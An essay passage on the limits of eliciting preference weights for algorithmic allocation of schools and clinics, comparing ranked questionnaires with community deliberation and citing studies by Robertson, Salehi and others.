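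The clinic questionnaires have the same limitation. A resident of South can choose between splits of ten clinics, but cannot ask for an eleventh, or ask why a clinic treats 30 patients a day in North and only 20 in South. The authority elicits every weight on the assumption that clinics in South treat 20. If they could also treat 30, an even split would serve 150 people a day in each district, which no division of the present clinics can do.

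One reply is to let people express more. Robertson and Salehi suggest that families could weight features of schools, such as distance or language programmes, or say which groups of children should have priority. The Pittsburgh project partly did this by drawing its factors from earlier interviews with the people involved. Robertson and Salehi cite it as a case where collecting preferences can build trust, because the participants had relatively equal power. Their description of the power as relatively equal seems generous, since staff held 46% of the vote and clients held none.

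A more ambitious reply is to let people discuss the goals before anyone elicits weights. *Expressiveness, Cost, and Collectivism* (2023), by Robertson, Albiston and colleagues, draws on 27 interviews with parents and the people who helped them enrol children in two neighbouring school districts. They argue that self-interested rankings are a poor way to reach shared goals such as integration, and that communities should settle those goals together. The algorithm could then optimise for the agreed goals, while families would still report only what they want for their own children. Feffer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion mathematically, because no voting rule they examined eliminates a conflict of values.

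People can also use the same software to inform discussion. In 2014 a doctoral student, Matt Kasman, showed San Francisco officials simulations of a proposal to give local children priority over children from underserved neighbourhoods. The simulations suggested that the proposal would make access less equal, and the officials rejected it. Robertson and Salehi want families to be able to run and question such simulations too.

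Discussion takes more time than answering a questionnaire, and disadvantaged participants often lack time. Robertson and colleagues found that parents with fewer resources struggled to express their needs through a ranked list, partly because researching schools took so much effort. An evening meeting would be even harder for someone who works shifts. Robertson and Salehi propose help with transport and childcare, but neither paper tests whether deliberation would lead to fairer assignments than rankings did.

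Deliberation also cannot remove all scarcity, and the authority still has to decide where to put its ten clinics. It can elicit weights for that decision and still leave room for the larger complaint, for instance by letting respondents reject both plans in a comparison and give a reason. If most people in South used that option to ask why their clinics treat so few patients, the authority would do better to spend its next budget on that problem than on another survey about weights.
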